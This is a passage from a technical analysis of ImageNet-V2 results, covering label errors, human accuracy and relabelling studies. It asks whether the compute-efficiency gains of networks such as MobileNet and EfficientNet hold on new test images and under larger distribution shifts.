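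They also found signs of the bias in the earlier votes. Matching with five votes per image instead of ten increased the accuracy drop from 12 points to 14. When they matched on five votes and checked against the rest, the matching votes overstated the true average by 2 to 3 points. The swing between the two rounds of measurement was larger, at 6.5 points, so the change of workers may also account for some of it.

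"Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication" reweighted the ImageNet-V2 images to match the original set's selection frequencies, meaning the share of annotators who judged that an image fit its label. Using the new frequencies directly, each based on 40 votes, reduced the average top-1 drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some bias remains in this estimate because 40 votes still give a noisy frequency. The jackknife, a standard bias correction, reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a fitted model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5. The last figure depends on the form of the fitted model, but using the 40-vote frequencies directly already removes about half the drop.

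The remaining 3.6 points could come from adaptive overfitting, from other differences between the images, or from bias that the correction didn't remove. Engstrom and colleagues give two reasons to suspect remaining bias. Some workers select images more readily than others, which adds noise that the correction doesn't account for. The original images also passed two rounds of human judgement, years apart, while the new ones passed only the later round. Unless some other difference made the new images easier, inflation shared by every network is therefore unlikely to be much above four or five points, and it could be zero.

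The correction also reduced the slope between old and new accuracy from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of error of 0.09. A uniform loss on the probit scale would give a slope of about 1.05 for a drop of 3.6 points, so the corrected slope is consistent with such a loss.

### People do equally well on both test sets

If the new images in ImageNet-V2 are harder to recognise, people should also do worse on them. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested this with five of their own team, who trained on other validation images and wrote a guide to the confusing classes. Each person labelled 1,000 original images and 1,000 new ones in shuffled order, and could consult 100 example pictures per class. They took a median of 26 seconds per image. The study measured multi-label accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it names any class that the reviewers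 judged to be present.

| Participant | Original images (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 |
| AdvProp (a large EfficientNet) | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| FixRes (trained on a billion Instagram images) | 95.5 | 89.6 |
| Human A | 91.9 | 91.1 |
| Human B | 94.7 | 93.9 |
| Human C | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| Human D | 95.7 | 94.8 |
| Human E | 97.3 | 96.5 |

No person's score changed by more than a point between the original images and ImageNet-V2. People were already close to a perfect score, but that doesn't fully explain the small changes. Human D and FixRes did almost equally well on the original images, yet Human D lost 0.9 points on ImageNet-V2 and FixRes lost 5.9. With 1,000 images from each set, a true human loss of two points would be easy to miss, but a loss of six or eight would not.

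The human results call for some caution because three of the five people had seen the images and labels while preparing the study, although they then stayed away from the data for six months. Humans D and E had seen none of the images or labels beforehand, and their results follow the same pattern. All five also helped review the final labels, which might favour human answers over network answers on both sets.

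ImageNet-V2 images are harder for networks than the original test images, and crowd workers scanning a grid of 48 pictures overlook them more often. Trained people who can spend half a minute on each image find them no harder. Engstrom and colleagues' correction therefore explains where much of the drop came from, but the drop still reflects a weakness in the networks, because people can recognise the objects.

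People and networks also make different kinds of mistakes. Shankar and colleagues found ten images that all five people got wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks got the same 27 images wrong, and 19 of those showed inanimate objects. On the 590 object classes, Human C scored above 99% on both test sets, while the FixRes network scored 95.0% on the original images and 89.1% on the new ones.

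Multi-label scoring also makes the networks' drop look smaller, at 5 to 8 points instead of 11 to 14. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the original drop to ImageNet-V2 having a larger share of images with several valid labels. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found more than one label for 48% of ImageNet-V2 images. Images with several valid labels probably explain part of the drop, but percentage points exaggerate how much, because multi-label scores are higher. On the probit scale, ResNet-50 loses 0.37 units by top-1 accuracy and 0.31 by multi-label accuracy, and with samples of 1,000 images that difference could easily be chance.

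### New labels for the original images

The labels on the original images also have problems. The workers who checked them never chose between classes, and most did not know what the other 999 were. If a search for "hammer" returned a picture of a toolkit, the picture was labeled "hammer".

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the whole validation set. They first gathered candidate labels from 19 networks, then chose six networks whose suggestions covered 97% of the labels that five experts had given to a sample of 256 images. They kept the original label where all six networks agreed with it, which left 24,889 images for human raters. Five raters judged each image, looking at up to eight candidate labels at a time and answering yes, no or maybe to each.

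A statistical model then combined the answers, giving more weight to reliable raters. For animals, which non-experts often confuse, it counted the original label as a sixth rater's answer. This left 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and Beyer and colleagues discarded the other 3,163 images because they had no labels left. Their new score, ReaL accuracy (for "reassessed labels"), is the share of images for which a network's first guess is one of the accepted labels.

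Gains among the strongest networks shrank under the new labels. Beyer and colleagues published the scores in the first two columns of figures below, and the last column is the difference between them.

| Classifier | Original top-1 accuracy (%) | ReaL accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.36 | 62.88 | 6.52 |
| VGG-16 | 71.56 | 79.01 | 7.45 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.10 | 82.94 | 6.84 |
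| ResNet-152 | 78.24 | 84.79 | 6.55 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.60 | 87.56 | 4.96 |
| BiT-L | 87.55 | 90.54 | 2.99 |
| Noisy Student | 88.38 | 90.55 | 2.17 |

Beyer and colleagues fitted separate lines to the weaker and stronger halves of their networks. A one-point gain on the original labels corresponded to a gain of 0.86 points on the new ReaL labels in the weaker half and 0.51 points in the stronger half. The improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 carried over in full, at 19.7 points on the original labels and 20.1 on ReaL. From ResNet-152 to Noisy Student, accuracy rose 10.1 points on the original labels but 5.8 on ReaL.

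Some shrinkage is inevitable near the top of any percentage scale, but the slope also falls on the probit scale, from 1.13 between AlexNet and ResNet-50 to 0.69 between ResNet-152 and Noisy Student. Mistakes in the new labels could also limit the best networks' scores, since even a perfect network can't match a wrong label. The original ImageNet labels have a ReaL accuracy of only 90.02%, lower than that of BiT-L or Noisy Student, so by this measure those two networks match the raters' opinions better than the original labels do.

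Shankar and colleagues found that top-1 accuracy and multi-label accuracy lay almost exactly on a straight line across their 72 networks. Most of those networks date from 2018 or earlier, before networks reached the scores at which Beyer and colleagues saw the largest shrinkage, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to.

The newest full relabelling supports the main pattern. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators, grouped related classes together for them, and had them draw a box around every object that stood out at first sight. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, including the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images had several valid labels.

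The new labels raised the score of EfficientNetV2, a supervised network with 87.1% accuracy on the original labels, by 1.2 points. EVA-02, the strongest network in the comparison at 91.3%, gained only 0.05 points. General-purpose models that handle both images and text, such as GPT-5.4, gained 5 to 6 points. Some of that gain may come from the labeling method, because Volkov and colleagues showed annotators the predictions of similar models and acknowledge that these may have influenced the annotators' decisions.

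Estimates of the share of images with several labels vary widely. Volkov and colleagues list earlier figures of 11% to 22%, while *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), an analysis of the mistakes that remain on ImageNet, cites a study that found several labels in 40–60% of a selected subset. The figure depends on how thoroughly annotators label each image. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, then changed the rule because people were labelling objects a few dozen pixels across that they could recognise only from context.

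Better labels can't fix every problem with ImageNet. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports classes that are near-synonyms, classes that contain other classes, and a systematic difference between the training and validation images. It also cites work that found images duplicated across the two sets, which a network could classify correctly from memory.

Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of ImageNet-V2's 10,000 images have wrong labels, based on cases where two very different models agree with each other but not with the label. The estimate may be too high, because they compare ImageNet-V2's single labels with the original images' new multiple labels, so a valid second label can look like an error. Still, a 4% label error rate would be more than enough to explain why PNASNet lost about two more points of top-5 accuracy on ImageNet-V2 than AlexNet's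 loss would predict.

### Learning the labellers' habits

Shrinking gains suggest that the best networks have learned something about how ImageNet images were labeled. Beyer and colleagues tested this by comparing networks with an imaginary "oracle" that picks at random from an image's valid labels. Most pictures in the class "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so the oracle would match the ImageNet label only 29.9% of the time, while the Noisy Student network matched it 71.1% of the time. The best networks outperformed the oracle across 253 ambiguous classes, and Beyer and colleagues concluded that a significant fraction of progress on ImageNet came from exploiting bias in the labels.

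The oracle is a weak baseline, however, because a network that named the most prominent object would often beat a random choice, even if it had learned nothing about how ImageNet's labels were chosen. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) provides a better test. Workers identified every object in 10,000 validation images and chose the main one. They saw more than one object in 2,156 images, and in 650 of those, most workers chose a main object that differed from the ImageNet label.

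Even on these 650 images, networks matched the ImageNet label much more often than random choice among the objects would. Tsipras and colleagues give the example of the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet. In pictures with that label, people tend to see a military uniform as the main object, but networks still predict "pickelhaube". They have probably learned that pictures containing both usually carry the helmet's label, which helps them score well on ImageNet but is of little use for describing a photograph.

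Volkov and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how often the best networks repeat ImageNet's wrong labels. EVA-02 matched the original label on about 43,900 of the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet class. It was right by the new labels on about 42,600 of the images whose original label was valid, so at most that many matches came from those images. The other 1,300 or more must come from the 4,150 images whose original label was wrong, which means EVA-02 repeated the wrong label on at least about a third of them. The same calculation gives at least a fifth for EfficientNetV2. Some of these matches will be ordinary confusions between lookalikes, such as two species of desert viper, and in some cases the original label may be right and the new one wrong. But EVA-02 makes mistakes on only about 3% of images with one correct label, so ordinary confusion is unlikely to explain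 a rate of about a third.

Some recent progress is of a different kind. Beyer and colleagues had raters review the networks' remaining errors and found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made steadily fewer clear mistakes. Tsipras and colleagues found that their workers agreed more often with the predictions of more accurate networks, though by 2020 the workers could hardly tell a good network's prediction from the ImageNet label.

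### Where AlexNet-level accuracy falls

Scores above about 80% top-1 accuracy depend most on how the labels were chosen, especially scores in the high 80s. If 12% of the original labels are wrong, a network that always named an object actually in the picture could score at most 88%, and only if it guessed ImageNet's choice every time several labels were valid. Any higher score would have to include some matches with wrong labels.

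AlexNet-level accuracy, about 56% top-1, is far below this range. At that level, most errors are failures of recognition, and a network can still improve a great deal without learning anything about the labellers. The harder target in Hernandez and Brown's second measurement, ResNet-50's score of about 76% top-1, is closer to the range but still below it.

The AlexNet target is also a top-5 score, which makes it less sensitive to how labels were chosen. Tsipras and colleagues found that top-5 accuracy allows for most confusions between objects in the same picture. But it also leaves some distinctions between classes untested. For example, ImageNet has five turtle classes, so a network that recognises a turtle can list all five and be marked correct without telling them apart.

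An old and a new network with equal scores in a safe range may not have learned equally useful things. VGG-16, with 71.6% accuracy, matched the "desktop computer" label 60% of the time, twice as often as the oracle, so networks learn some labelling habits well before they reach the highest accuracies. A modern network might learn them faster than AlexNet did. EfficientNet-b0 after four epochs would be the ideal test case, but none of these relabelling studies scored it.

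The closest substitutes for a network trained for four passes over the full training set are two 2019 networks in Beyer and colleagues' results, which were trained on only 10% of the ImageNet labels. They scored 61.4% and 62.2% on the original labels, not far above AlexNet. The new labels raised their scores by 7.7 and 7.6 points, compared with 6.5 for AlexNet, so they relied on ImageNet's labelling habits no more than AlexNet did. They are imperfect substitutes because they also had fewer labels from which to learn those habits.

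## Does the compute saving hold on ImageNet-V2?

Most of the compute saving probably holds on ImageNet-V2, though nobody seems to have measured it directly. Fully trained networks with equal accuracy on the original ImageNet images usually score within about a percentage point of each other on ImageNet-V2. Networks designed to need little compute tend to score slightly lower than others, and closing that gap would use up roughly a fifth of their saving.

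### The argument from matched accuracy

The case for an unchanged saving rests on three premises.

1. A network's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 depends only on its accuracy on the original images, by a rule that is the same for every network.
2. Under that rule, higher accuracy on the original images always means higher accuracy on the new ones.
3. The rule also holds for partly trained networks, at whatever point the efficiency measurement stops.

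If all three are true, networks that score equally on the original images also score equally on the new ones, and the efficiency factor stays at 44 no matter how far scores fall.

The first premise is only approximately true, because individual networks fall about a point above or below the common line, and a network below it needs extra compute to make up the difference. The second premise fits the results well, since the order of the 67 classifiers hardly changed. The ImageNet-V2 study didn't test the third premise, which concerns partly trained networks, because it scored only fully trained ones.

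### Turning a shortfall into compute

Suppose a cheap network ties with an expensive one on the original images but scores δ points lower on the new ones. The fitted line has a slope of 1.11, so the cheap network needs another δ / 1.11 points of original accuracy to catch up. If each of those points multiplies its compute by r, then

saving on new images = saving on original images ÷ r^(δ / 1.11)

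This assumes that the enlarged network stays the same distance below the line. Estimating r requires networks of the same design in several sizes. One of the best-documented families is MobileNet, designed for phones and other small devices (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017, *MobileNets*).

A layer of an ordinary convolutional network takes a stack of grids, called channels, and produces a new stack by running small filters over all the input channels at once. MobileNet splits this into two cheaper steps. It first filters each channel separately, then mixes the channels at each position. For filters D positions wide and N output channels, the cost relative to an ordinary layer is

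1 / N + 1 / D²

With 3×3 filters and 512 output channels, a depthwise separable layer needs 0.113 times as much computation as an ordinary layer, a saving of almost nine times. Howard and colleagues also trained a version of MobileNet with ordinary layers, which scored 71.7% using 4,866 million multiply-adds per image. The standard MobileNet, which uses depthwise separable layers, scored 70.6% using 569 million.

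VGG-16, a larger relative of VGG-11, needs about 15,300 million steps per image, 27 times as many as MobileNet. In tests by Recht and colleagues, the two models were almost equally accurate on the original images, but MobileNet was less accurate than VGG-16 on ImageNet-V2. Both sets of weights came from the same TensorFlow code library, so the gap isn't due to a difference in libraries.

| Network | Million multiply-adds per image | Original top-1 (%) | ImageNet-V2 top-1 (%) |
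|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (TensorFlow version) | 15,300 | 70.9 | 58.4 |
| MobileNet v1 | 569 | 71.0 | 57.4 |

MobileNet needs one more point on the new images, or 0.9 points on the original ones. A version with three-quarters as many channels per layer scored 68.4% with 325 million steps. The full version scores 2.2 points higher and uses 75% more compute, or about 29% more per point. At that rate, gaining 0.9 points would raise MobileNet's compute from 569 million to about 716 million steps, and its saving over VGG-16 would fall from 27-fold to about 21-fold.

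The amount of compute needed to gain a point of accuracy is uncertain. Howard and colleagues also varied the size of the input image, and each of the last 1.5 points gained that way took about 23% more compute, which would leave a 22-fold saving. But the increase needed per point grows as the network gets wider. It was about 10% between the quarter-width and half-width versions, and about 18% between half and three-quarter width. A MobileNet wider than the standard one would probably need an increase of more than 29% per point. At 40% per point, the saving would be 20-fold.

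Sampling error matters more, because each ImageNet-V2 score has a margin of about one point either way, as large as the shortfall itself. The margin on the difference is a little smaller because both networks were tested on the same images and tend to make the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues found that pairs of these classifiers agree on about 85% of images on average. If these two networks agree that often, the true shortfall could be between 0.2 and 1.8 points, and the saving on the new images would be between about 18-fold and 26-fold.

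MobileNet also lost more top-1 accuracy than any other classifier in the study, 13.6 points, and the most extreme of 67 results is usually partly due to chance. But it trailed VGG-16 on the other two versions of the new test set too, by 1.5 points on Threshold0.7 and 1.1 on TopImages. Its top-5 accuracy was slightly higher than VGG-16's on the original images (90.0% to 89.8%) but lower on ImageNet-V2 (79.4% to 80.5%). These comparisons aren't independent, since all three versions came from the same pool of photographs and probably share some of them, but they make it less likely that MobileNet fell behind by chance alone.

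The result also depends on which older network MobileNet is compared with. GoogLeNet needs 1,550 million steps per image, and its accuracy fell from 69.8% on the original images to 56.6% on the new ones, a larger drop than VGG-16's. At equal accuracy, GoogLeNet needs about 3.7 times as many steps as MobileNet on the original images and about 3.3 times as many on the new ones.

All these figures measure the compute needed to classify one image with a trained network. They would equal the saving in training compute only if both networks trained for the same number of epochs. In Hernandez and Brown's training measurements, most of MobileNet's 11-fold advantage over AlexNet came from training for fewer epochs, so the fall from 27 to 21 can't simply be applied to the factor of 44.

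### Other small networks

ImageNet-V2 results exist for several other small networks. NASNet and PNASNet, which researchers found by automatic search, both have mobile versions. SqueezeNet has very few weights. The last column below is calculated from the published scores and the fitted line.

| Network | Original top-1 (%) | ImageNet-V2 top-1 (%) | Drop (points) | Change in rank | Distance from line (points) |
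|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v1 | 71.0 | 57.4 | 13.6 | −2 | −1.2 |
| PNASNet mobile | 74.1 | 60.9 | 13.3 | −4 | −1.2 |
| NASNet mobile (TensorFlow) | 74.0 | 60.8 | 13.2 | −3 | −1.1 |
| NASNet mobile (PyTorch) | 74.1 | 61.6 | 12.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Inception v2 (TensorFlow) | 74.0 | 61.2 | 12.8 | 0 | −0.7 |
| BN-Inception (PyTorch) | 73.5 | 62.1 | 11.4 | +5 | +0.7 |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 58.2 | 45.3 | 12.8 | 0 | +0.9 |
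| SqueezeNet 1.0 | 58.1 | 45.0 | 13.1 | 0 | +0.7 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 0 | +1.5 |

MobileNet, PNASNet mobile and the TensorFlow version of NASNet mobile lie further below the line than any of the other 61 neural networks. Six of the 64 were designed to be small or use little compute: these three, the other copy of NASNet mobile and the two SqueezeNets. In a random ordering, three of those six would fill the bottom three places about once in 2,000 tries. The chance of a coincidence is higher than that, because NASNet and PNASNet are closely related and probably misclassify many of the same images, but the pattern still looks partly real.

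But the design may not be the cause, because differences in training or in how the code prepares the images can shift a score by as much as MobileNet's whole shortfall. BN-Inception and Inception v2 implement the same network from a single paper, yet the TensorFlow implementation led by half a point on the original images and trailed by 0.9 points on ImageNet-V2, a swing of about 1.5 points relative to the line. The two copies of NASNet mobile nearly tied on the original images but differed by 0.8 points on the new ones. The three networks at the bottom all came from the TensorFlow library, although so did the VGG-16 that MobileNet trailed.

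Even if the shortfall is real, it is too small to remove much of the saving. If each point of accuracy takes 29% more compute, as it does for MobileNet, a network would have to fall about three points behind on the new images before its saving halved. None of the neural networks in the study was more than 1.2 points below the line.

### EfficientNet

The 67 classifiers didn't include EfficientNet, the network behind the 44-fold figure. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) gives its ImageNet-V2 scores for comparison with a new family of networks called DeiT. EfficientNet's sizes run from B0 to B7, with larger ones slower but more accurate. Accuracy fell from 77.1% on ImageNet to 64.3% on ImageNet-V2 for B0, from 79.1% to 66.9% for B1, and from 80.1% to 68.8% for B2.

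B0 led ResNet-50 by 0.9 points on the original images and by 1.0 on ImageNet-V2. Hernandez and Brown report that B0 uses a tenth of the compute per image that ResNet-50 needs at that level of accuracy, and on these scores the whole saving carries over. B1 led ResNet-152 by 0.8 points on the original images but trailed it by 0.1 on ImageNet-V2.

The DeiT paper reports how many images per second each network can process on one graphics card, so we can estimate the effect of EfficientNet's shortfall without using the fitted line. The last two columns of the table below estimate how much faster an EfficientNet would be than a ResNet of equal accuracy, by interpolating between the published EfficientNet sizes. The ResNet-50 row extrapolates slightly below B0.

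| Older network | Original top-1 (%) | ImageNet-V2 top-1 (%) | Speed advantage at equal original accuracy | Speed advantage at equal ImageNet-V2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 63.3 | 2.7× | 2.6× |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4 | 65.7 | 3.3× | 2.8× |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 3.8× | 3.1× |

Against the two larger ResNets, EfficientNet loses 17% and 19% of its advantage, close to the roughly 20% that MobileNet lost against VGG-16. This proportional loss is more informative here than the size of the advantage. Speed is a poor proxy for compute, since B0 needs about a tenth of ResNet-50's arithmetic but runs only 2.2 times as fast.

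B0 compares well with ResNet-50 partly by luck, because ResNet-50 is itself a full point below the line. CaffeResNet-101, another network in the original study, also scored 76.2% on the old images, but it scored 64.3% on ImageNet-V2, the same as B0.

These scores also help show whether architecture search tuned EfficientNet to the original test images. According to the DeiT paper, EfficientNet's designers ran their search on the ImageNet validation set, so adaptive overfitting is a reasonable suspicion. B0 and B1 are 1.1 and 0.7 points below the line, which is consistent with overfitting. But the larger versions are enlargements of the same searched design, so they should also fall below the line if the search had fitted that design closely to the original images, and B2 to B6 are all on the line or above it. B4 and RegNetY-16GF, a network from a different family, both score 82.9% on the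 original images, and they score 72.3% and 72.4% on ImageNet-V2.

Another result in the DeiT paper suggests that a setting that saves compute can lose more accuracy on new images than on old ones. The researchers adjusted their largest standard network to read images 160 pixels wide instead of 224, which roughly doubled its speed. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points on the original images but by 3.9 on ImageNet-V2, where the fitted line would predict a drop of about 2.1. Enlarging the images to 384 pixels raised accuracy by 1.3 points on the original images and 0.9 on the new ones. These results come from a single network, but anyone who chose the smaller images by the original score would have underestimated the loss of accuracy on new images.

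### Training compute

All the networks in these comparisons were fully trained, but the 44-fold figure comes from EfficientNet after only four epochs. No published study seems to have scored EfficientNet on ImageNet-V2 at that stage. Nor does any seem to have measured how much training compute different networks need to reach a fixed ImageNet-V2 score. Researchers have examined whether partly trained networks follow the common line, but with larger changes in the images than those in ImageNet-V2.

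SqueezeNet comes closest to testing the saving at AlexNet's level of accuracy. It matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy with 3.6 times less training compute and finished only 1.5 points higher, so the finished network's scores are a reasonable guide to how it would have performed when it first matched AlexNet. SqueezeNet 1.1 fell from 80.6% on the original images to 69.0% on ImageNet-V2, but its lead over AlexNet barely changed, going from 1.5 points to 1.6. The 3.6-fold saving therefore probably holds almost in full.

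In *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018) tested fast-trained networks on a different set of new photographs. The networks came from a competition to reach 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet in the shortest training time. The best entries took less than 30 minutes at first and later under three. Hernandez and Brown report that the cost of training to this accuracy fell 184-fold during the competition, from $2,323 to $12.60. Entrants had tuned their training settings for speed on the validation images, so Coleman and colleagues checked whether the networks worked only on those images. They collected 2,864 new pictures from Flickr, covering 886 of the 1,000 classes, and retrained the networks with the entrants' code. On the new pictures, the fast-trained networks scored nearly as well as an ordinary ResNet-50, or better.

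This is good evidence that a hurried training schedule does not greatly reduce accuracy on new images, and unlike the other comparisons it concerns the training process. It is less informative about the factor of 44, because much of the gain in speed and cost came from hardware and from using it better, not from reducing the number of operations. Several entries were versions of ResNet-50, so for those the test compared training methods, not network designs. The images may also have been easy. Coleman and colleagues took the top five Flickr results by relevance for each class, a ranking that Recht and colleagues had avoided because it could favor easy images. With fewer than 3,000 images, a shortfall of one point would be hard to detect.

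They also found that training time could vary considerably between runs of the same code, by as much as 12% for the leading ImageNet entries. In the wider set of benchmarks they examined, most of the variation came from the number of epochs needed to reach the target. A loss of a tenth of the saving on new images would be hard to distinguish from this variation without repeated runs.

The 44-fold comparison depends equally on where AlexNet and EfficientNet fall relative to the fitted line. AlexNet scored 1.5 points more on ImageNet-V2 than the line predicts, so a partly trained EfficientNet that fell exactly on the line would trail it by 1.5 points after matching it on the original images. Closing that gap would take little extra training if EfficientNet were improving quickly at that point. If it were gaining three points per epoch, far below its average, it would need about half an epoch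 more, and the factor would fall from 44 to 39.

Researchers could test this saving directly by training AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0, saving each network after every epoch, and scoring all the saved versions on ImageNet-V2. The two training runs together would take fewer than 10^18 operations, which is very little by current standards. The size of the test set is a harder problem. With 10,000 new images, a gain as small as AlexNet's last 0.3 points would be difficult to distinguish from chance, so the measured saving could be anywhere between 30-fold and 44-fold even if EfficientNet had no shortfall.

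## What happens when the images change more?

ImageNet-V2 follows ImageNet's collection procedure, so its photographs differ only slightly from the originals. Other test sets contain drawings, odd camera angles or pictures from different sources, and accuracy on some of them falls much further. For networks trained only on ImageNet, ImageNet accuracy still predicts accuracy on most of these sets, so most of the compute saving should carry over. The prediction fails for some kinds of image, such as tissue slides from a new hospital, and for networks trained on large web collections.

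### Five harder test sets

For ObjectNet, contributors photographed objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The dataset shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

ImageNet-Sketch replaces photographs with black-and-white sketches of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-R uses paintings, sculptures, patterns and other renditions of 200 of them. Sketches lack much of the colour and texture information that a network may rely on.

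ImageNet-A consists of unaltered, labelled photographs chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them. They cover 200 classes and come from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and elsewhere.

Shirali and Hardt built LAIONet by selecting web images through their captions, whereas ImageNet's makers relied on workers' votes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), a philosophical study of what conclusions benchmark scores can support, reports that networks score much lower on LAIONet than on ImageNet but that their ranking stays stable. It concludes more generally that ImageNet rankings carry over to other image sets but absolute scores do not.

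A stable ranking doesn't guarantee the full compute saving, since EfficientNet-b0 could lose part of it and still finish well ahead of AlexNet.

### Effective robustness

A network's score on changed images depends both on how good it is in general and on how well it copes with the change. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two imaginary networks. One falls from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the new images, but it loses 14 points and the first loses only 5.

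To separate the two influences, they plot ordinary networks' scores on both test sets, fit a line, and measure how far any given network lies above or below it. They call this distance effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_orig(f))

Here β(x) is the accuracy that the line predicts on the new images for a network with ImageNet accuracy x. The line is fitted only to networks trained on the standard ImageNet images without any technique meant to increase robustness. The fit uses the logit scale, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, which behaves much like the probit scale.

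For example, the line predicts roughly 64% accuracy on ImageNet-V2 for a network with 76.2% on ImageNet. Among three networks close to that ImageNet accuracy, ResNet-50 has an effective robustness of −0.8 points, CaffeResNet-101 has 0.1, and a ResNet-152 also trained on some 10,000 further ImageNet classes has 2.1. Their ImageNet-V2 scores are therefore about 63%, 64% and 66%.

The logit scale also changes the earlier estimate for ImageNet-V2. AlexNet scored 1.5 points above a straight line in percentages, which suggested that a partly trained EfficientNet would need more training to match it. But AlexNet is 0.3 points below Taori and colleagues' line, and EfficientNet-b0 is 0.8 points below it, so AlexNet's apparent advantage came mostly from the choice of scale. If EfficientNet-b0 were also 0.8 points below the line after four epochs, it would trail AlexNet by about half a point. Making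 up that gap at three points per epoch would lower the factor from 44 to about 42, rather than to the 39 calculated earlier.

### Results for 204 networks

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. The networks included 78 ordinary ones (from AlexNet to EfficientNet), 86 that used a technique to increase robustness, and 30 trained on much more data.

For the ordinary networks, ImageNet accuracy explained nearly all the variation in scores on ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00) and most of it on ObjectNet (0.95). On two sets of video frames, r² was 0.95 and 0.83, with the lower figure from a set whose categories match ImageNet's poorly. Changing a network's architecture did little to raise its score above what its ImageNet accuracy predicted, and the same was true of most robustness techniques. Success against artificial corruptions such as blur or added noise rarely carried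 over to natural changes.

Results on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R follow the same broad trend, but on these test sets some training methods lift a network far above the line without extra data. On ImageNet-R, a network trained on heavily distorted versions of its images had an effective robustness of 11.2 points, and another trained to withstand deliberately misleading changes to individual pixels had 22.7 points.

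A technique can produce high effective robustness by lowering ImageNet accuracy, so high effective robustness isn't always useful. Taori and colleagues also compare each network's accuracy on the new images with that of the same network without the technique. On one video set, they scored each network on its worst frame among near-identical neighbours. Networks trained to resist misleading pixel changes averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness there, but their accuracy was 8.5 points lower than that of their ordinary counterparts.

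### Images chosen because one network failed

The relationship between ImageNet accuracy and ImageNet-A accuracy bends at ResNet-50's level. On ImageNet-A, networks with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above that level, each further point of ImageNet accuracy comes with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues attribute the bend to how the makers of ImageNet-A chose its images.

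An invented example shows how such a choice distorts comparisons. Three networks each classify 760 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and the test set keeps only the 240 that the first network got wrong. The first network now scores 0%. The second has a similar design and got 720 of the same photographs right as the first, so it gets 40 of the 240 right, or 17%. The third has a different design and got only 660 of the same photographs right, so it gets 100 of the 240 right, or 42%. All three are equally accurate on the full set, so the new scores mostly measure how much each network differs from the first.

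Mania and colleagues found that different networks tend to make the same mistakes, so AlexNet will usually misclassify a photograph that ResNet-50 misclassifies. On a test built from such photographs, later networks appear to improve very quickly. The same thing happened with Swag, a test of common-sense reasoning in language whose makers had used existing models to filter its questions. When Swag appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

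### Does the line hold for partly trained networks?

The efficiency measurement stops EfficientNet after four epochs, so it matters whether unfinished networks follow the same line as finished ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues tested this and several other variations in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on its original kind of data against its accuracy on changed data.

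| Original data | Changed data | Models | R² on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of its collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, similar classes from ImageNet pictures | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite photographs, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst-scoring region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
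| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Models fell on the same line largely regardless of architecture. On CIFAR-10, this included even methods with no neural network, such as nearest neighbours and random forests. Models trained on anything from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10 were less accurate but stayed on the line.

Miller and colleagues also scored their CIFAR-10 networks after every epoch, and the networks stayed on the line throughout training, with an R² of 0.99. They found the same on four other pairs of datasets, including the satellite photographs. This is the best available evidence that results from finished networks apply to the factor of 44. However, they didn't vary training duration on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues did vary the amount of ImageNet training data, down to one thirty-second of the images, and saw no change in effective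 robustness on ImageNet-V2. Although the experiments differ, an unfinished run on all the images may behave like a finished run on fewer, since both produce weaker networks from the same kind of data.

### Why there is a line, and when it breaks

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why the line appears. There are two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and each "image" is a list of d numbers equal to yμ plus random noise of standard deviation σ. A classifier with weights θ adds up the numbers according to those weights and answers with the sign of the total. It is right with probability

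acc_orig = Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) )

Now let the images change, so that μ becomes aμ + bΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and σ becomes cσ. Putting these into the same formula gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_new) = (a / c) × Φ⁻¹(acc_orig) + (b / cσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

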